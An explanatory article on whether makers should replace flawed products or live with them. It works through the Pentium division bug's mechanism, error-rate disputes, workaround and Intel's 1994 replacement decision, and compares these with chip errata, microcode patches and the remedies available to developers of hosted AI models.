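# Replacing a flawed product or living with it: the Pentium division bug, later chip flaws, and AI models

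## What a maker can do about a flaw in a product already in use

Makers of complicated products often discover flaws after people have started using them. They can then replace the flawed product, or leave it in use and limit the harm. Chip makers have long faced this choice. When Intel's Pentium processor was found to have a rare division error, the company at first turned away customers who could not show that they needed a replacement. In December 1994 it offered to exchange every flawed chip, which cost it $475 million, as Ken Shirriff recounts in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). For many flaws found since, chip makers have left the chips in use and changed the software instead. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a similar choice. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT.

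The choice depends first on what the maker can still change once the product is in use. For a chip, that is very little.

### Why a finished chip stays as it is

A processor is a piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring between them. *How are microchips made?*, by the Belgian research institute imec, describes the process. The factory lays a thin film of material on a silicon wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive layer and shines ultraviolet light through a mask, which is a stencil of the circuit. It then etches away the uncovered material and adds impurities that give each region its electrical properties. It repeats this cycle hundreds of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal that connects them, before it cuts the wafer into chips and packages each one. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers,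 according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns.

A chip's design is therefore a physical pattern. Shirriff, who studied the Pentium's circuits under a microscope, describes a grid in which the presence or absence of a transistor at each crossing fixes the contents of a table the processor uses for division. Correcting the table means moving transistors that lie beneath layers of metal. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) describes a laboratory technique that comes close to this, using a beam of ions to uncover buried circuitry and redraw the copper wiring. Engineers use it to test a planned correction weeks or months before the revised chips arrive, but nobody could treat millions of sold processors that way.

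To correct a design permanently, the maker changes one or more masks and produces a new stepping, a manufacturing revision of the chip. Steppings usually have names such as A1 or B2. A new number means changed wiring, and a new letter means that the transistor layers have changed too, which takes longer and costs more. *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* (Sarangi, Narayanasamy, Carneal and colleagues, 2007) describes such a revision as the most effective remedy but also the most expensive, since it requires engineering time and new masks, delays sales, and can introduce new errors. A new stepping doesn't fix the chips already sold.

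### Errata and microcode

An erratum is a flaw in a chip's design that the maker has documented. Intel (2026), in a specification update for one line of its Core processors, tells hardware and software companies to assume that every chip of a given stepping (design revision) has all the errata listed for that stepping. A manufacturing defect, by contrast, affects only some units.

An erratum is not in itself a reason to replace a processor, because every complex processor has many errata and most are obscure. Intel's document lists 37 and marks 36 of them "No Fix", meaning the company has no plans to correct them. In one, a USB port may send 15 signals where the USB standard specifies 16, with no known practical effect. Another can freeze the system if the chip is colder than 5°C while one of its supply voltages is low. *RemembERR*, a database of the errata that Intel and its competitor AMD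 published for their processors between 2008 and 2022, holds 1,128 distinct entries. The makers suggested no workaround for 35.9 percent of Intel's errata and 28.1 percent of AMD's. They also keep adding to their lists long after a product's release. In November 2025, AMD added 23 errata to a list it had first published in December 2022 (AMD, 2022).

One part of a processor, its microcode, can sometimes be changed after the chip is in use. The chip carries out simple instructions directly in circuitry but breaks complicated ones into sequences of smaller steps. Microcode is the set of these steps, stored in read-only memory on the chip. Intel could not change the Pentium's microcode, but its processors from the Pentium Pro of 1995 onward have accepted updates that override parts of theirs.

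Gwennap (1997) explains how microcode patches work in *P6 Microcode Can Be Patched*. When the computer starts, its BIOS (the built-in start-up program) directs the processor to copy a patch into a small memory, which on the Pentium Pro had room for 60 microinstructions. Special registers hold the addresses at which the original microcode goes wrong. When the processor reaches one of these addresses, it jumps to the patch, performs the corrected steps and returns to the original sequence. The patch memory loses its contents when the power is off (*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, 2019), so the computer has to load the patch again at every start.

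An update can also switch off a faulty feature, though this usually slows the chip. Even so, Gwennap judged in 1997 that neither method would work for a large majority of bugs. The patch memory is small, the simplest and most common instructions do not use microcode, and no patch can repair a circuit that fails to work. Intel admitted that a patch could not have corrected the Pentium division error even if the Pentium had accepted patches. Since then, Intel has used microcode updates to address problems as different as faulty voltages and Spectre, a security flaw disclosed in 2018.

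### The options for a chip

A chip maker that learns of a flaw in processors already sold has six options, which run roughly from the cheapest for the maker to the most expensive.

1. Say nothing. The maker corrects the design in the next stepping and tells nobody. This costs nothing unless someone else finds the flaw, at which point the silence becomes a second complaint.
2. Document the flaw. The maker publishes an erratum, and the companies that build computers or write software around the chip take on the work of avoiding it.
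3. Work around it in software. This is a field mitigation, a change to products already sold or deployed that reduces the harm of a flaw without removing its cause. The maker can issue a microcode update or new BIOS settings, and the authors of operating systems can change their programs so that the sequence of events that triggers the flaw never occurs.
4. Extend the warranty. The maker promises to exchange units that fail within a longer period. It pays only for failures, so the measure suits a flaw that wears chips out. It does little about a flaw that gives every owner the same wrong answer from the first day.
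5. Replace on request. The maker exchanges the flawed product for any owner who asks. The share of entitled owners who do ask is the take-up rate. People usually call Intel's 1994 offer a recall, but it was of this kind.
6. Take every unit back. The maker stops selling the product, tries to trace all the units in use and scraps its stock.

The ranking is a poor guide to the total burden on everyone, because a remedy that occupies a few engineers for a month can slow down a great many machines, and the owners bear that loss. Sarangi and colleagues observe that software workarounds typically reduce a processor's speed or functions. They give the example of an AMD erratum that affects a single instruction, and only under a very specific internal condition. A microcode patch would have to add idle steps every time the instruction ran, even when that condition was absent.

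*No Guarantees for Microprocessors* (1995), an editorial in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, argued that the maker must decide which flaws deserve a replacement, because a company that guaranteed its processors unconditionally would soon go bankrupt replacing them. It compared chips with cars, which a manufacturer recalls only for a flaw that could make the car unsafe to drive, not for scratched paint or a window that sticks. It also held that the maker should publish a flaw as quickly as possible and treat all its customers equally. The bankruptcy argument is hard to dispute, given how many errata each processor has. The comparison with cars is less helpful because a processor can give wrong results without putting anyone in danger, and the editorial offers no test as clear as safety for deciding which of those flaws deserve a replacement.

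### The options for a hosted AI model

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. When a model is hosted, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users send text and receive replies over the internet. The developer can therefore change the product for every user at once, without shipping replacements or collecting old units.

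A developer can keep quiet about a flaw or document it, just as a chip maker can. Beyond that it has seven measures.

| Measure | What the developer does | Effect on the weights | Nearest measure for a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions given to the model ahead of the user's text | None | New BIOS settings |
| Add filters | Runs separate software that checks requests or replies and blocks some of them | None | Operating-system workaround |
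| Retrain | Trains the model further and deploys the result | New weights | New stepping, but one that reaches existing users |
| Roll back | Replaces the deployed version with an earlier one | Earlier weights | None |
| Restrict access | Limits who may use the model, or for what | None | Sale for limited uses only |
| Retire | Removes the model from the service, normally after notice | Out of service | None; sold chips go on working |
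| Withdraw | Ends the supply because of a flaw or an order | Out of service | Taking every unit back |

The first two measures, a new instruction and a filter, are field mitigations. They are quick but leave the cause in place. A model may follow the instruction in most conversations and ignore it in others, and a filter misses some bad replies and blocks some harmless ones. Retraining can address the cause, but it takes longer and, like a new chip stepping, may introduce faults that the old version didn't have.

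To roll back a model, a developer puts a checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the weights, back into service. This can be much faster than retraining, because the earlier version already exists and has already been in use, but users lose whatever the newer version did better. Chip makers have no real equivalent, since they would have to manufacture and ship the older product again. Restricting access does have a precedent in hardware. Intel once sold 386 processors with faulty 32-bit multiplication labelled for 16-bit software only.

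The last two rows of the table use terms that need defining. Deprecation is notice that a developer will remove a model from a service, and retirement is the removal itself. Developers retire models for ordinary commercial reasons, such as the arrival of a successor. Withdrawal here means ending the supply of a model because of a flaw or an order to stop, though European Union law uses the word more narrowly.

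Flaws in AI models are also harder to identify than chip errata. A division has one right answer, and an engineer can check a chip against its published specification. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests. Some warmth is welcome in a conversation, and no specification defines exactly when it becomes a defect. A developer may therefore have to decide whether a behavior is a flaw before choosing how to respond.

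### Weighing replacement against living with the flaw

A simple comparison helps organize these decisions and view the cases side by side, though no company is known to have used it to decide what to do.

> Cost of replacing = (units in use × take-up rate × cost per unit) + scrapped stock
>
> Cost of living with the flaw = mitigation + remaining harm + lost trust

The cost per unit covers the new product and the work of exchanging it. Scrapped stock is the flawed units the maker can no longer sell. Mitigation includes any speed or function users give up, and remaining harm is the harm the flaw still causes after mitigation. Lost trust is the business the maker loses because it did not replace the product. Neither side includes the cost of designing a corrected version, because a maker that plans to keep selling the product will usually correct it anyway.

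The cost of replacing a flawed product can depend heavily on how many owners ask for a replacement, as some invented figures show. Suppose that five million flawed chips are in use, each exchange costs $200, the maker would scrap $50 million of stock, and living with the flaw would cost $300 million in all. If 10 percent of owners ask for a new chip, replacement costs $150 million and is clearly cheaper than living with the flaw. If 60 percent ask, it costs $650 million. The two options cost the same if 25 percent ask, but the maker has to announce its offer before it knows how many will.

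When a maker decides what to do about a flaw, it knows its stock, its cost per unit and roughly how many units it has shipped, but not how many are still running. It has to guess the take-up rate, which probably depends on how much publicity the flaw receives and how much trouble the exchange is for the owner.

The remaining harm is often no better known. It depends on how often the flaw occurs and how serious the effects are, and Sarangi and colleagues found that the errata documents gave only a limited view of frequency. Frequency is hard to estimate partly because 49 percent of the errata in *RemembERR* appear only when two or more different kinds of trigger coincide, so a maker cannot just count how often one event happens. Intel's entries sometimes note that the company has not observed an erratum with any commercially available software, which is reassuring but covers only what Intel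 has seen so far. Lost trust is the hardest harm to estimate. *Microprocessor Report* expected customers to judge a chip vendor by its response to bugs, but could not put a figure on the effect.

Harm to users costs the maker money only if it leads to lawsuits, penalties or lost sales. A maker that counts only its own costs may therefore reasonably choose to leave a flawed product in use when its customers, given the harm to them, would want it replaced.

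For a hosted model, the same terms have very different values. The take-up rate is 100 percent, because the developer switches everyone over, and the direct cost per user is close to nothing. The equivalent of scrapped stock is the work that went into the abandoned version. The rest of the replacement side is mostly disruption to people who had built software or habits around the old behaviour, and the developer may know as little about that as a chip maker knows about take-up. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, cannot switch everyone over. It can publish a corrected version, but each person who holds a copy decides whether to replace it.

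## The Pentium division bug: its cause and how often it mattered

Outsiders cannot check how often most chip flaws occur or how much damage they do, but the Pentium's division error is an exception. Engineers and mathematicians who had never seen Intel's design worked out from the wrong answers alone which numbers trigger the error, how large it can get and how rare it is for random numbers. Even so, Intel's and IBM's published estimates of how often a spreadsheet user would encounter it differed by a factor of almost 400,000.

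### Division two bits at a time

The Pentium stores fractional numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a significand, which holds its digits, and an exponent, which sets its size. The divider works on the significands, which are scaled to lie between 1 and 2. The exponents do not affect the bug.

In school long division, you guess a digit, multiply the divisor by it and subtract, and if the guess was wrong you try again. The Intel 486, the Pentium's predecessor, divided this way in binary and produced one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. For the Pentium, Intel chose a faster method called SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently. It works in base 4, so each step yields two bits, and it allows the quotient digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If one digit is slightly too high, a negative digit after it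 can correct the error. *Intel's $475 million error* illustrates this with a decimal example, in which a divider that guesses 3 for the first digit of 29 can use −1 for the second, because 3 × 10 − 1 = 29.

Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the procedure. Call the divisor d and the current remainder p, which starts out as the dividend. Each step has three parts:

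1. Look up a digit q in a table, using the leading bits of p and d.
2. Subtract q × d from p.
3. Multiply the result by 4 to get the next p.

Each digit is worth a quarter of the one before it, so the quotient is

> q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + q₃/64 + …

Edelman's small example is 1.875 ÷ 1. The first digit is 2, which leaves −0.125, and multiplying by 4 gives −0.5. The next digit is −1, which leaves 0.5, and multiplying by 4 again gives 2. A third digit of 2 leaves 0, so the quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. The second digit could also have been 0, in which case the third would have been −2 and the quotient would have been the same, 2 − 2/16 = 1.875.

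Because two digits are often acceptable, the chip can choose one using approximate values of p and d. Its table has a row for each value of the first seven bits of p and a column for each value of the first four bits after the binary point in d. With eleven bits in total, the table has 2¹¹, or 2,048, cells.

This tolerance has a limit. If every remaining digit were +2, they could account for a remainder of 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor. So p must stay between −8/3 × d and 8/3 × d, because outside that range no choice of later digits can produce the right quotient. Edelman describes the idea that SRT division corrects its own mistakes as a popular misconception. The method allows a choice between two valid digits but can't recover if an invalid digit is chosen.

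### Five cells that held 0

The cells above the 8/3 line stand for remainders that should never occur, and Intel filled them with 0. On the flawed chips, five cells just below the line, which the divider could reach, also held 0 instead of +2. When a division lands on one of these cells, the chip subtracts nothing from a remainder already close to its limit. It then multiplies that remainder by 4, making it more than ten times the divisor.

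The five cells are in five different columns, for divisors that begin in binary with 1.0001, 1.0100, 1.0111, 1.1010 or 1.1101. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* describes the dangerous divisors in more familiar terms, taken from Tim Coe, who designed floating-point circuits at Vitesse Semiconductor. They lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or just below one of these numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two.

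For random numbers, the bug affects one division in 9 billion, because of the way the chip adds. A full division takes 34 steps. If every cell of the lookup table were equally likely at each step, about one division in twelve would go wrong, and Intel could hardly have missed it.

Adding long numbers is slow because a carry may have to travel from the last digit to the first. The Pentium's divider postpones this work with a carry-save adder, which keeps the carries as a separate number. In decimal, it would turn 499 + 222 into 611 with 110 still to be added. But the table lookup needs a single value for p, so a second circuit adds the top seven bits of the two parts and ignores the rest. If adding the ignored bits would have produced a carry into the top seven, the lookup lands one row too low. A correct table allows for this by holding a valid digit in both cells.

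Ken Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error*, simulated the flawed table with an ordinary adder and found that the division never reached the bad cells. Where two digits are valid, the Pentium's table tends to hold the higher one, which subtracts more and moves the remainder away from the top edge. With the carry-save adder, a lookup that lands one row low sometimes returns the lower digit, which is still valid but leaves a larger remainder than the higher digit would have.

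Several such coincidences have to occur in a row. Edelman showed that the divider can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly beneath it, and that it must have reached that cell from the very top of the −1 or −2 region, with the ignored bits as large as they can be. He also gave a new proof of Coe and Peter Tang's result that a division can fail only if the fifth to tenth binary places of the divisor are all ones. The necessary pattern takes time to build up, so no division fails before its ninth step, and the first eight digits are always right. This limits the error to about 0.00005 when both numbers lie between 1 and 2.

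### 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727

Coe found the best-known example without owning a Pentium. Andreas Kaiser, another engineer discussing the bug online, had collected 23 reciprocals that the chip calculated incorrectly. Coe inferred from their pattern that the divider worked in base 4, and from their rarity that it used a carry-save adder. He built a software model of the divider and predicted that this division would produce nearly the worst possible error. He then drove to a computer store and borrowed a demonstration machine to check, according to Moler, in *A Tale of Two Numbers*.

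The dividend is about 1.000365 and the divisor about 1.4999995 when each is scaled to lie between 1 and 2. In binary the divisor is 1.0111 followed by 17 more ones, so it is in a dangerous column and has the required run of ones. Edelman's procedure then goes as follows.

| Step | Remainder ÷ divisor | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66691 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.33236 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.32944 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.31775 | −1 |
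| 5 | −1.27098 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.08393 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.33572 | −1 |
| 8 | 2.65712 | +2 |
| 9 | 2.62848 | 0, should be +2 |

At step 7, both 0 and −1 are valid quotient digits. An exact lookup would have returned 0, and the division would have ended correctly. The Pentium's lookup landed one row low and returned −1, which pushed the remainder up towards its limit of 2.66667. Step 8 then used the cell beneath the bad cell, and step 9 used the bad cell itself.

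The remainder at step 9 is about 3.94. The chip should have subtracted twice the divisor, but it subtracted nothing, and multiplying by 4 gave about 15.77. The register that holds the remainder covers only −8 to 8, so the value wrapped around to −0.23, which is 16 too low. Losing 16 after the multiplication is equivalent to losing 4 before it. The chip had scaled the dividend down by 2²² at the start and had since multiplied the remainder by 4 eight times, so the loss in the original dividend is 4 × 2²² ÷ 4⁸ = 256. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) traces this kind of overflow through the dangerous columns.

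Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, reported typing (4195835 / 3145727) * 3145727 into the Windows calculator and getting 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835. The correct quotient is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave about 1.33374, an error of 61 parts per million.

### How the entries went missing

Intel published its explanation on 30 November 1994 in a 31-page white paper by Sharangpani and Barton, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. According to the passage Shirriff quotes, Intel's engineers computed the table correctly, but a script that loaded it into the chip's logic array left out a few entries. Many engineers found this reassuring. Mike Schmit, an assembly-language programmer, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that the bug was not a conceptual design error and did not change his confidence in Intel's engineers.

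Shirriff's examination of the silicon is hard to reconcile with Intel's account. He reconstructed the lookup tables of a flawed chip and a corrected one from their transistor patterns. The flawed table has 16 wrong cells rather than five, though the other 11 have no effect because the divider never reaches them. Since a lookup can land one row low, a designer has to lower some of the boundaries between regions by 1/8. The 8/3 line at the top should stay where it is, but the wrong cells are where they would be if someone had lowered it too. Pratt had already suspected this mistake in his paper, which first appeared in 1995.

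A script that accidentally dropped entries would be unlikely to drop all those along one edge. Shirriff suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, because Intel used "script" to mean the program that generated the table, and that program contained the wrong formula. His reading of the statement is a guess, since examining the chip can't reveal what Intel's engineers meant by "script". But a wrong boundary explains all 16 incorrect cells on the chip, so the bug was a mathematical error after all.

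Intel's testing was also poorly suited to catching this error. The Pentium had a built-in test for this table, but it could only confirm that the cells held the values Intel intended. Pratt points out that engineers who believe a cell is unreachable will not design a test that reaches it.

Shirriff found that Intel fixed the bug simply by filling every unused cell at the top and bottom of the table with 2s. This removed the jagged edge where the mistake lay and reduced the number of rows in use in the logic array from 112 to 74. Gwennap had reported in 1994 that Intel added a few terms to the array for the missing cells.

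### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel and IBM each estimated how many divisions it takes, on average, to produce one error, and divided that by the number of divisions a user performs in a day.

In its white paper, Intel assumed that every bit pattern was equally likely, which gives one error in 9 billion divisions. Intel ran more than a trillion test cases and found a consistent rate, which Gwennap wrote that most observers accepted. Intel also assumed that a typical spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day. At that rate, 9 billion divisions take 9 million days, or about 24,600 years. Intel's published figure of 27,000 years is somewhat higher than these rounded inputs give, but the difference is minor.

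IBM (1994), which had just halted shipments of Pentium computers, rejected both inputs. Its researchers argued that people divide the results of other sums, not random bit patterns, and that simple decimal sums produce dangerous divisors surprisingly often. On a computer, 4.1 − 1.1 can give a number just below 3, with a long run of ones, because binary cannot represent 4.1 or 1.1 exactly. When IBM added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $4.57, one result in 300 was a dangerous divisor. With two-digit dollar amounts, the figure was one in 2,000. IBM settled on one divisor in 1,000 and estimated that one dividend in 100,000 would then trigger the error, which gives one error in 100 million divisions.

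IBM estimated the number of divisions from the speed of the chip. A 90 MHz Pentium carries out about 75 million instructions a second, and IBM assumed that one in 16,000 was a division, or 4,687 divisions a second. A user whose spreadsheet calculates for 15 minutes (900 seconds) a day would perform 4.2 million divisions daily. At one error per 100 million divisions, that user would encounter an error about every 24 days.

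Combining each company's error rate with the other's number of divisions shows where the disagreement comes from.

| | Intel's rate: 1 in 9 billion | IBM's rate: 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's 1,000 divisions a day | 24,600 years | 274 years |
| IBM's 4.2 million divisions a day | 5.8 years | 24 days |

IBM's figure for the error rate was 90 times Intel's, and its figure for the number of divisions was about 4,200 times Intel's, so the two companies disagreed mostly about how often people divide.

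IBM's figure for that is very hard to defend. The bug is deterministic, so a division that comes out right once will come out right every time. Gwennap pointed out that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats old divisions, since only a few numbers change each time. He also noted that most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second, and he invited readers to imagine one that contained 4.2 million different numbers over a day. He called IBM's halt a marketing ploy, because IBM sold PowerPC processors that competed with Intel's.

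IBM's error rate of one in 100 million is easier to defend, although Pratt measured higher rates. Gwennap considered IBM's figure an extreme upper bound because it did not account for how often people divide by whole numbers, which cannot trigger the bug. Pratt started with a database containing only the number 1, combined its entries at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and fed the results back in. He did this once with the Pentium's own division and once with a corrected version. The Pentium made 12 errors in 50 million divisions, or about one in 4 million. Some of these errors spread to other entries and produced about 1,700 more wrong numbers.

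Pratt found a far higher error rate for divisions of what he called bruised integers, which are whole numbers under 100 with a millionth subtracted. About one in 400 of these divisions had a relative error of at least one part in a million. For example, the Pentium gave 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 as 0.333329, when the correct answer is 0.33333329.

Shirriff considers such examples contrived, since anyone who starts with numbers that are off by a millionth has little reason to complain about a slightly inaccurate quotient. That objection is fair for Pratt's bruised integers but weaker for IBM's 4.1 − 1.1, where the Pentium could turn an input error in about the sixteenth digit into an error in the fifth.

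### Who was likely to meet the bug

In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt put the error rate anywhere from one in 40 billion operations to one in a few thousand, depending on the program. The trade magazine *PC Week* concluded from its own tests that people who often divide large numbers could encounter an error as often as every 44 days, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (1994).

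Gwennap broke the risk down by type of user, keeping Intel's rate for random numbers:

- People who used only word processors and similar software faced no risk, because most programs never use floating-point division.
- Spreadsheet users were very unlikely to see an error, and most errors would fall in digits they ignored.
- Engineers running simulations might perform 100 million divisions a day. They could expect an error about every three months in double precision, the more exact of the two usual number formats.
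- A few mathematicians might perform 9 billion a day, and could expect an error daily.

He concluded that Intel's estimate of 27,000 years might be a little too long but was reasonable for ordinary users. He also concluded that mathematicians needed a different processor and probably had to redo their earlier work. For comparison, he estimated that a Pentium would run for an average of 200 years before failing physically, though such a failure would usually crash the computer, while a wrong division gave no warning.

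Reports from users also favoured Intel. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) says that the company found no natural occurrence of the bug in the large set of tests it runs on every version of its mathematical software, Mathematica, and that no user had reported the bug in real work. The only relevant support calls came from people asking why Mathematica did *not* fail on the examples in the newspapers. Shirriff believes that the only person ever to notice the bug in actual use was Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who made it public after it spoiled his calculations with prime numbers.

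Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million flawed chips. If every owner had been Intel's typical user, there would have been about one wrong division every two days worldwide, compared with about 190,000 a day if every owner had been IBM's typical user. It is hard to believe that 190,000 errors a day would have produced only one confirmed sighting, but the lack of reports mainly shows that *noticeable* errors were rare. More than 80 percent of the errors fell beyond the sixth digit, where few people would look, and someone who did see a slightly wrong result would probably have blamed the program. Edelman thought that a proper assessment of the risk might be impossible.

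The evidence supports Intel's view that the division bug would never affect most owners. But Intel based this view on a typical user, and a small group of owners was almost certain to get wrong answers at some point. Intel could not tell from its sales records who they were.

### The software workaround

Intel could change neither the microcode nor the division table in Pentiums already sold, but software could keep dangerous divisors away from the table.

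Moler (1994), in *A New Hardware/Software Pentium FDIV Workaround*, described a method that he had developed with Coe and Terje Mathisen, a programmer at Norsk Hydro. Moler worked at MathWorks, which makes the mathematical software MATLAB. His first idea had been to divide, check the answer by multiplying back, and try again with scaled numbers if the result was too far off. But it was difficult to define "too far off". The new method checks only the divisor, before the division. If the divisor is in a dangerous band, the program multiplies both numbers by 15/16 and then divides. The quotient stays the same, because

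> (15/16 × x) ÷ (15/16 × y) = x ÷ y

In Coe's example, scaling reduces the divisor from just under 1.5 to just under 1.40625. The scaled divisor begins with 1.0110 in binary, and the table's column for those digits is correct. The factor has to move divisors out of all five dangerous bands without putting them in another. Moler's earlier choice of 3/4 didn't do this, because it moved a divisor just below 1.5 to just below 1.125, which is in another dangerous band. Gwennap gave the factor in Intel's version as 7/8, probably by mistake, since 7/8 of a number just below 3 is just below 21/8, which is also in a dangerous band. The program scales the numbers in the chip's longest number format so that rounding does not spoil the result.

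At first the three men rescaled only divisors in five very narrow bands. After a conference call with Intel on 1 December, they widened the test because Coe and Tang had not been able to prove that the narrow version caught every dangerous pattern. Mathisen then measured the slowdown. An ordinary division took 40 clock cycles. With the workaround, a division on a flawed chip took 58 cycles for a safe divisor and 64 for a dangerous one, or 45 to 60 percent longer. A corrected chip running the same code took 44. Programs divide so rarely that Mathisen doubted anyone would notice, and Gwennap put the slowdown from such fixes at under 5 percent.

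The workaround slowed programs only slightly and, as far as its developers could tell, corrected the bug in every program that used it. But it was hard to distribute. Mathisen saw no way for an operating system to intercept the division instruction, so software companies had to build the fix into each program. Lotus did so for its spreadsheet 1-2-3, and Intel prepared a version for compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs. Owners still had to obtain the new versions, and software that its maker no longer updated went without the fix. On 2 December, while he was still refining the code, Mathisen wrote that Intel would probably have to replace the chip for anyone who demanded it.

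## Intel's refusal, its reversal and what the replacement cost

Mathisen's prediction came true eighteen days later, on 20 December 1994, when Intel offered a corrected Pentium to any owner of a flawed one who asked. The company had known about the division error for about half a year, and since November its engineers had been deciding case by case which callers needed a new chip.

### From Intel's discovery to the first news story

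Intel found the error before any customer reported it, though sources differ on the month. *Intel's $475 million error* gives May 1994, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Pentium Chip Replacement Offered by IBM*, gives June. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, writes that he later heard it was May or June, and that Intel had been testing a similar divider for its next processor, the P6 (sold as the Pentium Pro).

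Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, wrote in *How We Miscalculated*, about a year after the affair, that the error worried Intel at first but that its study of the risk, which produced the figure of 27,000 years, reassured it. Shirriff quotes the view inside Intel as "This doesn't even qualify as an errata." Intel corrected the design and told nobody. Hill (1995) reported in *Computers*, a Wall Street Journal article, that Intel planned to introduce the corrected version as its plants stepped up production. Intel kept selling flawed chips in the meantime.

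Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, was counting prime numbers on several computers. On 13 June he noticed that his count below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. He spent the summer looking for mistakes in his program and found that his compiler was producing faulty code. He worked around the fault, started again in September, and found another discrepancy on 4 October. He traced it to a single division, 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. He then ruled out the compiler, the motherboard and the circuits connecting the processor to other components, and finally checked a demonstration machine in an office-supply store.

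Nicely called Intel on 24 October. Six days later he had only an informal acknowledgement that the company had reproduced the error, so he emailed a dozen people and magazines and asked them to test their own machines. One recipient passed the message on, and it reached a public online forum on 1 November. The next day an Intel manager told Nicely that his analysis was essentially correct, that Intel had found the problem itself, and that corrected chips were available in sample quantities. Two arrived the day after.

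*Electronic Engineering Times* broke the story on 7 November. According to the passage reproduced in Abort Retry Fail's *Intel*, the company confirmed that it had discovered the glitch "midyear" and fixed it with a mask change. Intel also said it would replace the chip for concerned customers. Shirriff thinks the affair might have ended there if Intel had not then restricted who could get a replacement.

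### Replacement for those who needed it

Grove describes the restriction as a judgement about risk. Intel replaced the chips of people whose work seemed likely to involve many divisions. It tried to reassure everyone else by explaining its analysis and offering to send them its white paper.

CNN reported the story around 22 November. Nicely dates the broadcast to the 21st, while Grove remembers a crew arriving on the 22nd and the report airing on the 23rd. Newspapers followed, and thousands of owners telephoned Intel. Many were angry that the company had kept quiet about the flaw since the summer, and they also resented the interviews.

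On 30 November, Intel spokesman Howard High told the Los Angeles Times that the company was handling requests case by case and that calls had peaked the day before. He said Intel was arranging replacements for people who did highly technical work and for those with an "emotional concern" about the bug. This stated policy was looser than a strict test of need, but an owner still had to persuade an Intel engineer, whose job was to explain why most callers had nothing to worry about.

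IBM undercut this policy the same day by offering new Pentiums to its customers who were worried about their calculations. Compaq also said early on that it would replace its customers' chips. Dell, AST Research and Gateway 2000 stood by Intel's assurances. An owner's chances of getting a new chip without an argument therefore depended partly on which company had made the computer.

Grove writes that by early December computer sales, replacement requests and every other tangible sign suggested that Intel was getting through the problem. But Intel's *Form 10-K* (1996), its annual filing with the US financial regulator, lists twelve lawsuits that consumers brought between 29 November and 19 December. The consumers accused Intel of breaking its warranties, advertising deceptively and failing to disclose the error. Intel settled all the lawsuits in 1995.

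### IBM's halt and Intel's reversal

On Monday 12 December, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers and published its estimate that a spreadsheet user could get an error every 24 days. Grove recalls that Intel's phones started ringing furiously. Other computer makers, who had sounded constructive the week before, became anxious.

IBM had reasons to make trouble for Intel besides its competing PowerPC processor. Analysts thought it resented the "Intel Inside" advertising campaign, which had taught buyers to care more about the processor than about who built the computer. Jerry Banks, an analyst at the research firm Dataquest, read IBM's earlier replacement offer as an attempt to win back some control from Intel. The offer also cost IBM little, because only a small fraction of its computers contained a Pentium and Intel was supplying the corrected chips free, though the two companies were still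 arguing about who would pay for the service calls.

These interests are a good reason to distrust IBM's estimate, which most analysts considered overstated, according to Hill. Nicely, who had no processor to sell, also said his own view was closer to Intel's. But IBM's refusal to ship the product changed Intel's position even if IBM was wrong about spreadsheets. Intel had been asking owners to trust its judgement that they were safe, and now the company that had created the IBM PC publicly disagreed. Few owners could check either company's arithmetic. After 12 December, a corporate buyer who kept flawed machines would have had to justify disagreeing with IBM.

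Grove writes that Intel changed its policy on Monday 19 December. The company announced the change on Tuesday the 20th, which is probably why sources give both dates. Owners no longer had to give a reason for wanting a replacement. The offer was good for the life of the computer, and Intel would also pay for installation. In a conference call, Grove apologized for the interviews: "To some people this seemed arrogant and uncaring." He still called the flaw "an extremely minor problem", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intel to Offer Replacements for Flawed Chip*.

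### Grove's account of the mistake

When Intel reversed its policy, Grove said the company's error had been to presume to tell people what they should worry about. He continued to think its analysis of the bug was sound.

*How We Miscalculated* gives two deeper causes. The first was the "Intel Inside" campaign, which Intel had aimed at people who bought computers, although its actual customers were the companies that made them. The campaign persuaded the public that the processor *was* the computer, so the public expected Intel to answer for the processor. The second was Intel's size. It had become the world's largest semiconductor maker, bigger than most of its customers, but its managers still thought of it as a supplier of parts to engineers, who, unlike a family buying its first computer, expect chips to have errata.

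He also admits he was one of the last people to understand this. News from outside reached him through layers of managers, and he concluded that executives should hear directly from customers, junior employees and critics. He and the Stanford professor Robert Burgelman wrote in a paper that Intel's reluctance to replace the chips had "escalated the event" into a crisis, as Stanford GSB (1996) reported.

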